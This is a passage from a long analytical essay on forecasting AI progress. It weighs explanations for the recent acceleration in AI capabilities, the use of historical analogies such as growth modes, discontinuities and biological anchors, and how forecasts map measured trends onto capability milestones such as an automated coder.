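The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The industry hasn't sped up fourfold, so each company may have had the same one-time increase in its rate of improvement, Anthropic later than OpenAI. Few people credited AI coding assistants for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when those tools were much weaker.

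This fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. The explanations differ more in what they predict. Companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for solving problems. If this takes up 5% of a company's training compute, the company can expand it tenfold by shifting compute from other training. Once it takes up half, its share can at most double. If that expansion drove the speed-up, the pace should eventually fall, but if AI's help with research drives it, the pace should hold or rise as models improve.

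The earlier break is also hard to attribute to a single cause. Epoch AI points out that within a few months, companies began using more reinforcement learning, giving models more compute while they answer, and having them write out their reasoning. Forecasters have only this one episode from which to judge which of these changes can continue.

Rising spending may explain another part. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. He notes that more revenue means more money for compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, because money also pays for experiments, staff and practice tasks. Spending is also part of a separate, slower feedback loop, in which companies earn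 more from better models and spend the earnings on improving them further.

Even the acceleration in revenue could happen without any company's growth rate rising. Todd describes OpenAI's revenue as growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with ten times as much revenue as Anthropic, and the two keep growing at constant rates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Their combined revenue then grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The combined growth rate keeps rising until Anthropic makes up nearly all of the revenue. Growth then stays near tenfold only if Anthropic can keep up its own rate at that size.

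### OpenAI's falling loss

Pretraining loss provides evidence on the acceleration from a different company and stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Under the simple scaling law, steady growth in compute makes the loss fall by less each year, so ordinary scaling would have slowed the decline.

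OpenAI gives most of the credit to research and computing and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Both this and METR's 80% figure for Anthropic can be true, because the claims concern different companies and OpenAI's covers only pretraining and several months when its models were weaker.

*gw's Shortform* (2026) gives a more detailed version of the research explanation, in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as the result of two years of research. The company could then have released a backlog of ideas and put its unused compute to work within a few months. The pseudonymous author, gw, treats this as the baseline against which other explanations should be judged.

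If gw is right, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide than the recent rate. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91 in March 2023, and a recent model's is about 0.76, an average fall of roughly 0.04 a year. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. A model would reach that range in about five months at the recent rate, but would take nearly a year and a half at the long-run average.

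The pace could stay high even after a backlog runs out, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Once OpenAI had a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began solving open problems in mathematics one after another. He thinks similar advances in pretraining are conceivable as soon as 2027. Deep learning researchers have a long history of missing simple ideas for years, which favours this view. But testing a new pretraining method may require an expensive experiment, unlike checking a proof, which doesn't require training a model.

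The bend may also be partly due to how OpenAI measured it, as Toby Ord suspects. Zvi mentions a problem with tokenizers, the programs that split text into the pieces a model predicts. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, and the chart may not correct for this. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the loss per piece can rise even when a model predicts the whole text equally well. If the change added 5% to the loss, GPT-4's 0.91 would be about 0.96 on the new scale, and progress before 2026 would have been faster than it looks on the chart. The true ratio would then be well below seven, though a tokenizer change in 2024 can't by itself produce a bend in 2026.

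The choice of test text is harder to rule out as a cause. The test text is OpenAI's own code, so a shift in the training data towards similar code would lower the loss without making the model better at much else. OpenAI similarly says that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of how they were trained. The mathematical results suggest that the newest models became much more capable. They don't show that the improvement was seven times faster, or that the lower loss caused it, since many things about the models changed at once.

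### Task difficulty instead of current ability

All these explanations start from what AI systems can already do. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, argues that forecasters should start from how difficult the remaining tasks are. AI systems first master the tasks that are easiest for them, which are often not the ones people find easiest. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before a robot could reliably clear a table. A system that can do 80% of the tasks in a job may therefore be much less than 80% of the way to doing the whole job.

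One way to judge a skill's difficulty is by how long evolution had to refine it. People and their ancestors have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but doing algebra for only a few thousand. By this standard, impressive results in mathematics are weak evidence of how soon AI can do work that depends on perception or on acting sensibly in unfamiliar situations.

Erdil's argument applies directly to Kwa's model, in which each step in capability removes a similar fraction of the remaining work. If a tenth of research tasks are far harder than the rest, automation stalls at 90% and the labour speed-up stalls at tenfold, however quickly AI improves at everything else. METR's evidence that AI already helps a great deal doesn't rule this out, because AI assistants could be speeding up only the easier tasks.

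The weakness of the approach is that people have been poor at judging in advance how difficult tasks will be for AI. Few expected AI to do research mathematics before it could use a computer reliably, and Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that such abilities would appear at particular levels of loss. Erdil's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly become able to do the remaining tasks. It is much less helpful for estimating how long they will take, since that requires a scale of difficulty and knowing where AI research falls on it.

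### How knowing the causes changes the range

Evidence about what drives the trend has narrowed the range of plausible outcomes for the next year, because it makes a sudden halt look less likely than the curve alone would. When METR finished its work, Anthropic had already trained several stronger models that it had not released, and METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead. Even if the rival explanations are right, and the trend reflects a backlog of research or a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, growth would more plausibly slow than stop.

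For forecasts of five years or more, the same knowledge has widened the range. A forecaster with only a trend line might consider a somewhat faster or slower exponential, but one who takes the feedback loop seriously also has to consider growth that fades within a few years and growth that becomes explosive. Which of these happens depends on exponents that nobody has measured directly. A doubled pace doesn't show which is coming, because AI can speed up research a lot while each further improvement still gets harder faster than AI's help grows.

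If Anthropic held its staff and compute roughly constant for a few months while its models improved, its rate of algorithmic progress would show whether AI's help was more than offsetting the growing difficulty of research. No company is likely to run that experiment while competing with others, so forecasters will have to estimate the exponents from data in which all the inputs rise together.

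## Weighing analogies and historical precedents

The record of AI covers only a few years, so forecasters who want evidence about large changes of pace look further back, to the evolution of the human brain, the farming and industrial revolutions, and inventions such as the atomic bomb. These precedents can suggest possibilities that a fitted curve leaves out. It is less clear how much probability they add to those possibilities, partly because people tend to choose precedents after forming a view about AI.

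### How an analogical argument works

An analogical argument compares a *source*, which people know something about, with a *target*, which they want to know about. Because the two share some features, the arguer concludes that the target also has a further feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Other planets orbit the Sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons, so Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that the other planets might be inhabited too.

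Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy. Consider the argument that microbes may live on Mars because they live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the warmer Mars was probably the better place for life because cold hinders life.

The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore looked at how features are connected within the source. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), she required that the two cases share some observable features, that those features be causally linked in the source to the feature being inferred, and that the cases have no known difference in anything essential to that link. Reid's argument is weak on the second requirement, because he couldn't explain how having a moon helps to produce life.

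Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks Hesse's conditions are slightly too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and crooked path, and suggested that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal connection between those features and attraction to metal points. Bartha asks anyone arguing by analogy to state what connects the features in the source, whether a cause, a proof or a strong correlation, and then to check whether the target lacks anything that the connection depends on.

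An argument that passes this test shows that a hypothesis is *plausible*, which for Bartha means that it deserves investigation, but more is needed to show that it is *probable*. His *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* compares analogies of different strength. The Victorian engineer William Froude found a law that relates the wave resistance of a model ship to that of a full-sized one. If the ship is 20 times as long as the model, and the model moves at the matching speed, the ship's wave resistance is 20³, or 8,000, times as great. Engineers could make reliable predictions because a tested law covered both ships. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought the lines in hydrogen's spectrum might follow the simple ratios of a vibrating string. They hoped to find a law covering both but didn't have one, and the ratios turned out to be wrong. Experiments on mice fall in between, because mice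 and humans share most of their genes and researchers can alter a mouse to make the match closer.

No one has found an equivalent of Froude's law for intelligence, and most of the common analogies for AI seem to resemble the hydrogen case.

| Source | Feature carried over to AI | Connection in the source | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | A modest change in brains brings an enormous gain in ability | Larger brains made language and culture possible | Evolution did not select for building technology |
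| Farming and industry | Growth switches to a far faster rate | The economy reached a scale that allowed new methods | Whole societies changed, over generations |
| The atomic bomb | Power jumps once a threshold is crossed | Each fission sets off at least one more | No known equivalent threshold in AI |
| The human brain | An AI needs a similar amount of computation | The brain's activity produces intelligence | AI systems learn and compute differently |

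Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes human evolution as a sign that a small improvement in a mind can disproportionately increase what it can do. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lines separated roughly six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objects that evolution never selected for the ability to build rockets. That ability could therefore appear suddenly as a by-product, whereas AI companies work on making their systems useful at every stage.

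That is the kind of difference Bartha tells people to look for, and it weakens the analogy a good deal but doesn't defeat it. Companies train base models to predict text, not to be useful, so large gains in ability could appear as a by-product there too.

### Farming, industry and the next growth mode

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson treated economic history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth. He fitted his model to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC, most derived from population. He also included the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, though brain size isn't economic output.

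| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

If the next speed-up is as large as a past one, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson found this estimate remarkably precise, but the precision depends on how he joined the growth modes together. He also tried adding up four exponentials, which splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, and gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. The two versions fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson describes the industrial revolution as a 60-fold speed-up that cut the doubling time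 from 900 years to 15. Another speed-up of that size would mean doubling every three months. In the abstract of a later version of his paper, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

The early data are also thin. The hunting mode relies heavily on two genetic estimates of population, about 10,000 people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. Those two estimates alone imply a doubling about every 220,000 years, very close to the fitted figure.

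Some of the dates implied by Hanson's preferred model have now passed. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next growth mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The model also has industry's contribution overtaking farming's in 2020, with output growing by about 5.5% a year, midway between the rates of the two modes. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year. These misses count against the model's exact numbers much more than against the general idea that growth can shift from one mode to another.

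To Christiano, the same history looks more like one process that kept accelerating than a series of switches. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of output took: 1,000 years for the one that ended in the year 1000, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. Continuous acceleration would give people more warning than a switch, because doublings would shorten step by step. Since 1975, though, doublings have taken 20 years or more. Hanson had also tried a hyperbolic curve, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

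### Hanson and Yudkowsky on surface likeness

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the use of such precedents in 2008 on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly, perhaps within weeks, that it would far surpass the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to arrive as farming and industry had, through many inventions spread across an economy, even if that economy then grew very fast.

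Yudkowsky's *Surface analogies and deep causes* argues against inferring that two things are alike in one way because they are alike in another. A computer chip can add because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because its beads of solder resemble the beads of an abacus. The designers could have done this even if no abacus had ever existed. Yudkowsky accepts that people can extrapolate between cases produced by the same underlying causes, such as one year's Christmas shopping and the next. He thought farming, industry and a self-improving AI had little in common beyond the label.

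*The weak inside view* applies this to trends. The number of transistors on a chip doubled regularly for decades while human engineers designed the chips, and the pace presumably depended partly on how fast they think. Someone who extends the trend into a period when AI systems design the chips assumes that the pace will continue without one of its probable causes. The same objection applies to any extrapolation of METR's time horizon into a period when AI does most AI research.

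Hanson answered that his argument did involve causes. He suggested, for example, that a new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density. He also denied that a comparison needs detailed causes to be useful, since social scientists often learn from abstractions that leave them out. He warned that people who build their own causal story of a particular case (the *inside view*) usually predict worse than those who ask how similar cases turned out (the *outside view*).

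Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that grouping AI with farming and industry already requires causal reasoning about what matters in each. I don't see how Hanson can avoid this reasoning for growth modes, because three or four cases can't show which shared features matter.

 

Showing that an analogy is weak removes a reason to believe its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true, as his own main example shows. He used the phrase "science by voodoo doll" to criticize researchers who expected their neural networks to become intelligent because brains are networks too. A later reader remarked that the passage had aged poorly, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks. The researchers' argument was still weak, because likeness to a brain didn't tell anyone how much data and computing power the networks would need, or how to train them.

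### The reference class problem

Taking the outside view means choosing a *reference class*, a set of past cases to group the new case with. Every case belongs to many such classes. A fifty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs with both smokers and marathon runners, but the two groups have different death rates, and few people are in both.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that people can't escape the reference class problem by treating probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies, because they still have to decide which facts about the case their belief should depend on. He concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional, so "the probability that this person dies within ten years" is incomplete until someone states what it is conditional on.

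Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes how AI debates get stuck in "reference class tennis", with each side choosing a different set of precedents. One blogger grouped the idea of an AI-driven transformation with beliefs in a coming new world and claimed that none of those had ever come true, which makes a transformation look absurd. Hanson grouped it with growth transitions, of which he counted about four, and in that class it looks almost due. A third person might choose the 66 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, whose costs mostly kept to their trends, and expect nothing out of the ordinary.

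Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), argue that someone who predicts for many individuals at once can use purely statistical tools to limit the reference class problem. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can check its predictions against every grouping it cares about. They say the same tools can't settle an individual case. The arrival of human-level AI is such a case, but a forecaster can still try several defensible reference classes and report how far the answers differ.

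### Yudkowsky and Christiano on abrupt progress

In 2021 Yudkowsky had a long exchange with Christiano, which Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents as a successor to the debate with Hanson. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, which would be faster than anything in economic history, and the one-year doubling requires growth of 100%.

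His main reason was that a very capable AI will have a slightly less capable predecessor that is already worth a lot of money. Companies will compete to improve it, and with so many people looking for improvements, few large ones will be left to find. He attributed past jumps in progress to earlier neglect. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo quickly overtook the best human Go players in 2016, but hardly anyone had invested much in computer Go before then.

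Yudkowsky doubted that investors and researchers are so thorough. An important idea can go unnoticed for years, and a system that lacks one essential part may be worth little until someone adds it. He also thought world output was the wrong measure to watch, because regulation and slow adoption could keep AI's effect on the economy small until very late.

Christiano pressed him on base rates, arguing that if a missing idea can hold back AI until its discovery causes a sudden jump, such jumps should also be common in the histories of solar panels, rockets and semiconductors. This is a good challenge because it turns an argument about one unprecedented event into a claim about many past ones.

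Christiano and Yudkowsky also made a nearer-term forecast, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Since Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely, the result favours his outlook by about 2 to 1. It is stronger evidence about how fast AI was improving than about whether progress comes in jumps, because rapid but smooth progress would also have led to gold.

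### How often technology trends jump

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for the kind of record that Christiano had in mind. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by one metre a year and then rose by 121 metres in one year, the jump would be 120 years. The group called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years and robust if it stood out clearly from the earlier trend.

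Ten events passed both tests, including the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it. Grace adds five robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts 53 smaller or less robust events in all.

At most ten of the 37 trends, or 27%, had a large robust jump. That share is probably too high for technology in general because, according to AI Impacts, the researchers began with about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many from people who answered a request on Facebook or Quora. AI Impacts says it did not try to estimate how often jumps occur in arbitrary trends. Many of the records are also long. If they averaged a century, ten jumps in 3,700 years of records would give a trend about a 1.3% chance of jumping in any five-year period.

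The definition is also hard to apply to AI, because a year of progress is a much larger change on a fast trend. At the long-run pace of METR's time horizon, a ten-year jump would be more than 18 doublings, enough to raise a model's time horizon from 16 hours to about 6.5 million hours. The rise from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which made a strong impression in early 2026, was about five months ahead of the long-run trend. By this standard AI has had no large jump on METR's measure, but a much smaller jump could matter more than the *Great Eastern* did.

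A jump in a measure is also different from a jump in importance. The discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* mentions that penicillin and the Haber process, which made cheap fertiliser possible, did not count as discontinuities under the group's narrow definition. Building heights, by contrast, could jump without a matching advance in technology, which they tracked very badly, because a record could leap when somebody decided to pay for a very tall building. OpenAI's possible backlog of pretraining ideas would be a similar case.

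Together, the counts support Christiano's view that big jumps are unusual and rule out the stronger claim that technology never jumps. They provide little evidence about changes in slope, which the AI record seems to contain.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy used an analogy with the brain to forecast when *transformative* AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra made several estimates of the computation needed to train such an AI, and drew each estimate, or *anchor*, from biology. One group of anchors started from the computing power of a human brain and allowed for different lengths of task that the AI might have to learn. Another anchor was the total computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors, projected how fast affordable computing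 power and algorithms would improve, and calculated when someone could afford to train such an AI. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* reports the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) objects that we can learn almost nothing about how much computation an AI will need from how much the brain uses. It opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used a similar comparison to predict strong AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky points out that a brain also runs on roughly 20 watts, and nobody concludes that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. In Bartha's terms, the arguer hasn't shown that the quantity being compared determines the result in both cases. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to first find a quite different method that needs less computation. He thought it far easier to predict that AGI would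 come than to predict when.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report to set a bound, not to pinpoint a date. If brute-force training would be enough by some year, AI is unlikely to take much longer. This is a much better use of a weak analogy. But as Yudkowsky had already argued, anyone who treats the report's figures as an upper bound should expect AI sooner than the report's median.

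By 2026, a date in the 2050s looked much too late. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to one parameter unrelated to biology, the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had assumed about 30%, based largely on a single paper about image recognition, and had acknowledged that this part of the model had received the least work. The later estimate was 200%. Combined with somewhat faster growth in computing power, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold.

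A rough calculation shows that this mattered much more than the anchors did. Alexander puts the gap at around twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in 21.6 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in 11.7. A hundredfold error in the anchor would change the second figure by only two years. Alexander also finds that dropping every anchor except the one based on a human brain with tasks of hours to days barely changes the model's results.

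Yudkowsky's shorter timelines look better than Cotra's, but the more compute-efficient method he expected to replace deep learning hasn't appeared, and progress so far has come from the kind of steady improvement Cotra was measuring. Nostalgebraist had warned that the elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, and briefly named the forecast of algorithmic progress as one of them. The analogy gave the calculation a target of roughly the right size, though nobody can confirm that until the target is reached.

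### Adding analogies together

A forecaster who finds each analogy weak may still be impressed that several agree. How much that agreement should count depends on why they agree.

Suppose a forecaster gives abrupt AI progress a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. The forecaster thinks that human evolution, the industrial revolution and the atomic bomb would each be twice as likely to look the way they do if AI progress is going to be abrupt as if it is going to be gradual. This factor of 2 is the *likelihood ratio*, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds.

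If the three analogies are independent, their ratios multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The odds become 8 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to 67%.

But perhaps all three depend on one assumption, that complex systems in general tend to cross thresholds. Say this assumption has a 66% chance of being true if AI progress will be abrupt and a 30% chance if it will be gradual. If it is true, each precedent has a 90% chance of looking as it does, and if it is false, 5%. One precedent then gives

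(0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.611 / 0.305 = 2.0

Counting all three precedents means cubing both 0.9 and 0.05, which gives a ratio of 2.2. The probability rises to 35%, compared with 33% after a single precedent. The other two add little because the first has already made the forecaster fairly sure of the assumption. Even a hundred more could not raise the ratio above 0.66 / 0.30, which is also 2.2.

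Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, found the same saturation in physics. Black holes should emit a faint radiation that nobody can detect from Earth, so physicists look for a counterpart in fluids that trap sound much as a black hole traps light. Dardashti and colleagues show that such experiments can raise the probability that black holes radiate if a common assumption links the fluid to the black hole, but that even experiments on a very wide range of fluids would not establish it conclusively.

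Others doubt that the experiments show anything about black holes. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018), argue that the experiments can confirm only claims about the fluid. Bartha's *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* illustrates the difficulty with an example. Someone tosses a coin and, depending on the result, fills two boxes with coins biased towards heads or fills both with coins biased towards tails. If a coin from the first box lands heads, that is evidence about the coins in the second, even if nobody can open it. The evidence carries over only because one toss decided the contents of both boxes. Nobody has shown that the industrial revolution and the next decade of machine learning share an underlying factor that would let evidence about one carry over to the other.

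The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. AI forecasters already know about the industrial revolution, so it has probably influenced the original 20%, and rereading a vivid account of it is no reason to multiply the odds again. Precedents for gradual progress, such as solar panels and most of the trends that AI Impacts examined, should be weighed in the same way. A single precedent that favored gradual progress by 2 to 1 would cancel nearly all of the rise from 20% to 35%.

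Even a likelihood ratio of 2 is generous for an analogy that no tested law supports. Such an analogy can justify widening a range of dates or keeping abrupt progress among the futures that a planner prepares for. A forecaster who starts at 20% would need a combined ratio of more than 4 to make abrupt progress the more likely outcome, and the evidence for that would have to come from AI itself or from precedents that don't share an assumption.

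## Getting from a measured score to a sequence of capability levels

Even with the right curve, a forecaster still has to work out which abilities each score corresponds to. That takes separate evidence, and there is far less of it than there is for the curve.

### Abilities along the loss curve

OpenAI has matched several points in its log-perplexity record with what its models could newly do.

| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | New ability |
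|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a recent model) | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | Unknown |

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these points. He doesn't know what the last range will bring and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for it yet. A correct prediction in 2023 that the loss would reach 0.76 in 2026 would have given no reason to expect research mathematics. Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear where on the graph.

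One reason is that log-perplexity averages over every token in the test text, while an ability may depend on very few of them. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and a new model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 90%. The model has gained the skill, but its log-perplexity has fallen by only ln(90)/10,000, or 0.00045. That is about 0.3% of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, too little to notice on a chart.

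Abilities can also improve while the loss barely changes. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but by Lee's figures their time horizon grew roughly 90-fold, from 4 minutes to about six hours. The six-hour figure follows from Lee's description of Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours as double GPT-5.2's. Zvi credits almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to reasoning and other training after pretraining.

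Older benchmarks had the same problem. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the 2015 scores, but could not have anticipated that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

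### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a chess spectator who can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves without playing as well as he does, but can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, someone might be confident that AI will surpass people without knowing which abilities will come first.

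In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander replies to the psychologist that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, so at some point AI will exceed human intelligence. He says his case needs nothing more complicated than this.

Forecasting the endpoint is safer than forecasting the path, partly because it rules out fewer possibilities. If ten different paths each have a 9% chance and all lead to the same endpoint, that endpoint has a 90% chance, but a forecast of any one path will probably be wrong.

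The best reply is that the spectator is confident because Kasparov had already won a great many games in many different ways. Nobody has watched several civilisations build superhuman AI, so the belief that all paths lead there has to rest on trends and theory, and it is only as reliable as they are. Pinker's own objection is that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others. If he is right, AI may pass people in one ability after another rather than at a single point, and predicting the endpoint would then require predicting much of the path.

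An endpoint without a date is also not much use for planning, since "at some point" covers both 2028 and 2090.

Some people have predicted paths fairly well. In a 2021 blog post, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo described the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls his forecast a basically reasonable history of the first four years. He got the general direction right but some details wrong. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI-written propaganda he predicted never came. Scott Alexander, who wrote the assessment, also volunteered for Kokotajlo's project, and we can't tell how often such forecasts succeed from one that people remember because it did well.

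### How the AI Futures Model sets a finishing line

The AI Futures Project's model converts measured quantities into dated capability levels in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, ending at the Automated Coder (AC). In the second, it takes over *research taste*, the judgement about which experiments to run and how to interpret them, ending at the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI systems do the research themselves, progressing to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, and then to superintelligence, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines as being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

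The original method for dating the Automated Coder had four steps:

1. Use past models to relate METR's time horizon to effective compute.
2. Choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
3. Work out how much effective compute a model needs to reach that horizon.
4. Simulate the growth of effective compute, including the help that partly automated coding gives to research, until it reaches that amount.

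The time horizon matters here only because it sets the endpoint. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses", mainly the unknown horizon in the second step and strong disagreement over how superexponential the horizon's growth will be.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* reports that METR has suggested substantially automating AI research might require a horizon of only tens of hours. Some people have considered a horizon of 125 years for an Automated Coder, which is a stricter standard. That is about 250,000 working hours, or 12.6 doublings above 40 hours. Those doublings would take a little over four years at four months each, and more than seven years at seven months each. The suggestion of tens of hours already looks doubtful, because Benjamin Todd estimated a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models available in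 November 2026, and people still directed the research.

Smaller disagreements about the requirement matter less. Going from METR's estimate of 16 hours for Claude Mythos to one working year, or 2,000 hours, takes about seven doublings. Requiring three working years instead adds another 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3).

| Horizon required for an AC | Doublings from 16 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
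|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three working years | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |

Tripling the requirement delays the forecast date by 6 or 11 months, while changing the doubling time moves it by 21 months or more. Few forecasters can narrow the requirement to within a factor of three, but for those who can, the remaining uncertainty about it matters less than uncertainty about the doubling time.

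A three-year horizon doesn't even have a clear meaning. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, asks whether an AI with that horizon could replace a person on a three-year project who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job with no feedback at all. We can't tell from the data, because METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

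Lifland and colleagues published their own ranges for the Automated Coder in August 2026, assuming that companies go as fast as technology allows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

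These three forecasters used the same model and definition, yet their medians were 26 months apart. The model makes each forecaster's assumptions consistent with one another, but the forecaster has to supply them.

### Coding uplift and revenue

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* still called the time horizon the best single piece of evidence about coding automation. By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the extra part, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

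months until AC = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

D is the doubling time in months, U_now is today's uplift, and U_AC is the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder (AC). Kokotajlo's median estimates were 5 months for D, 2 for U_now and 20 for U_AC. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table shows how the result changes if one of his values changes.

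| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Today's uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |

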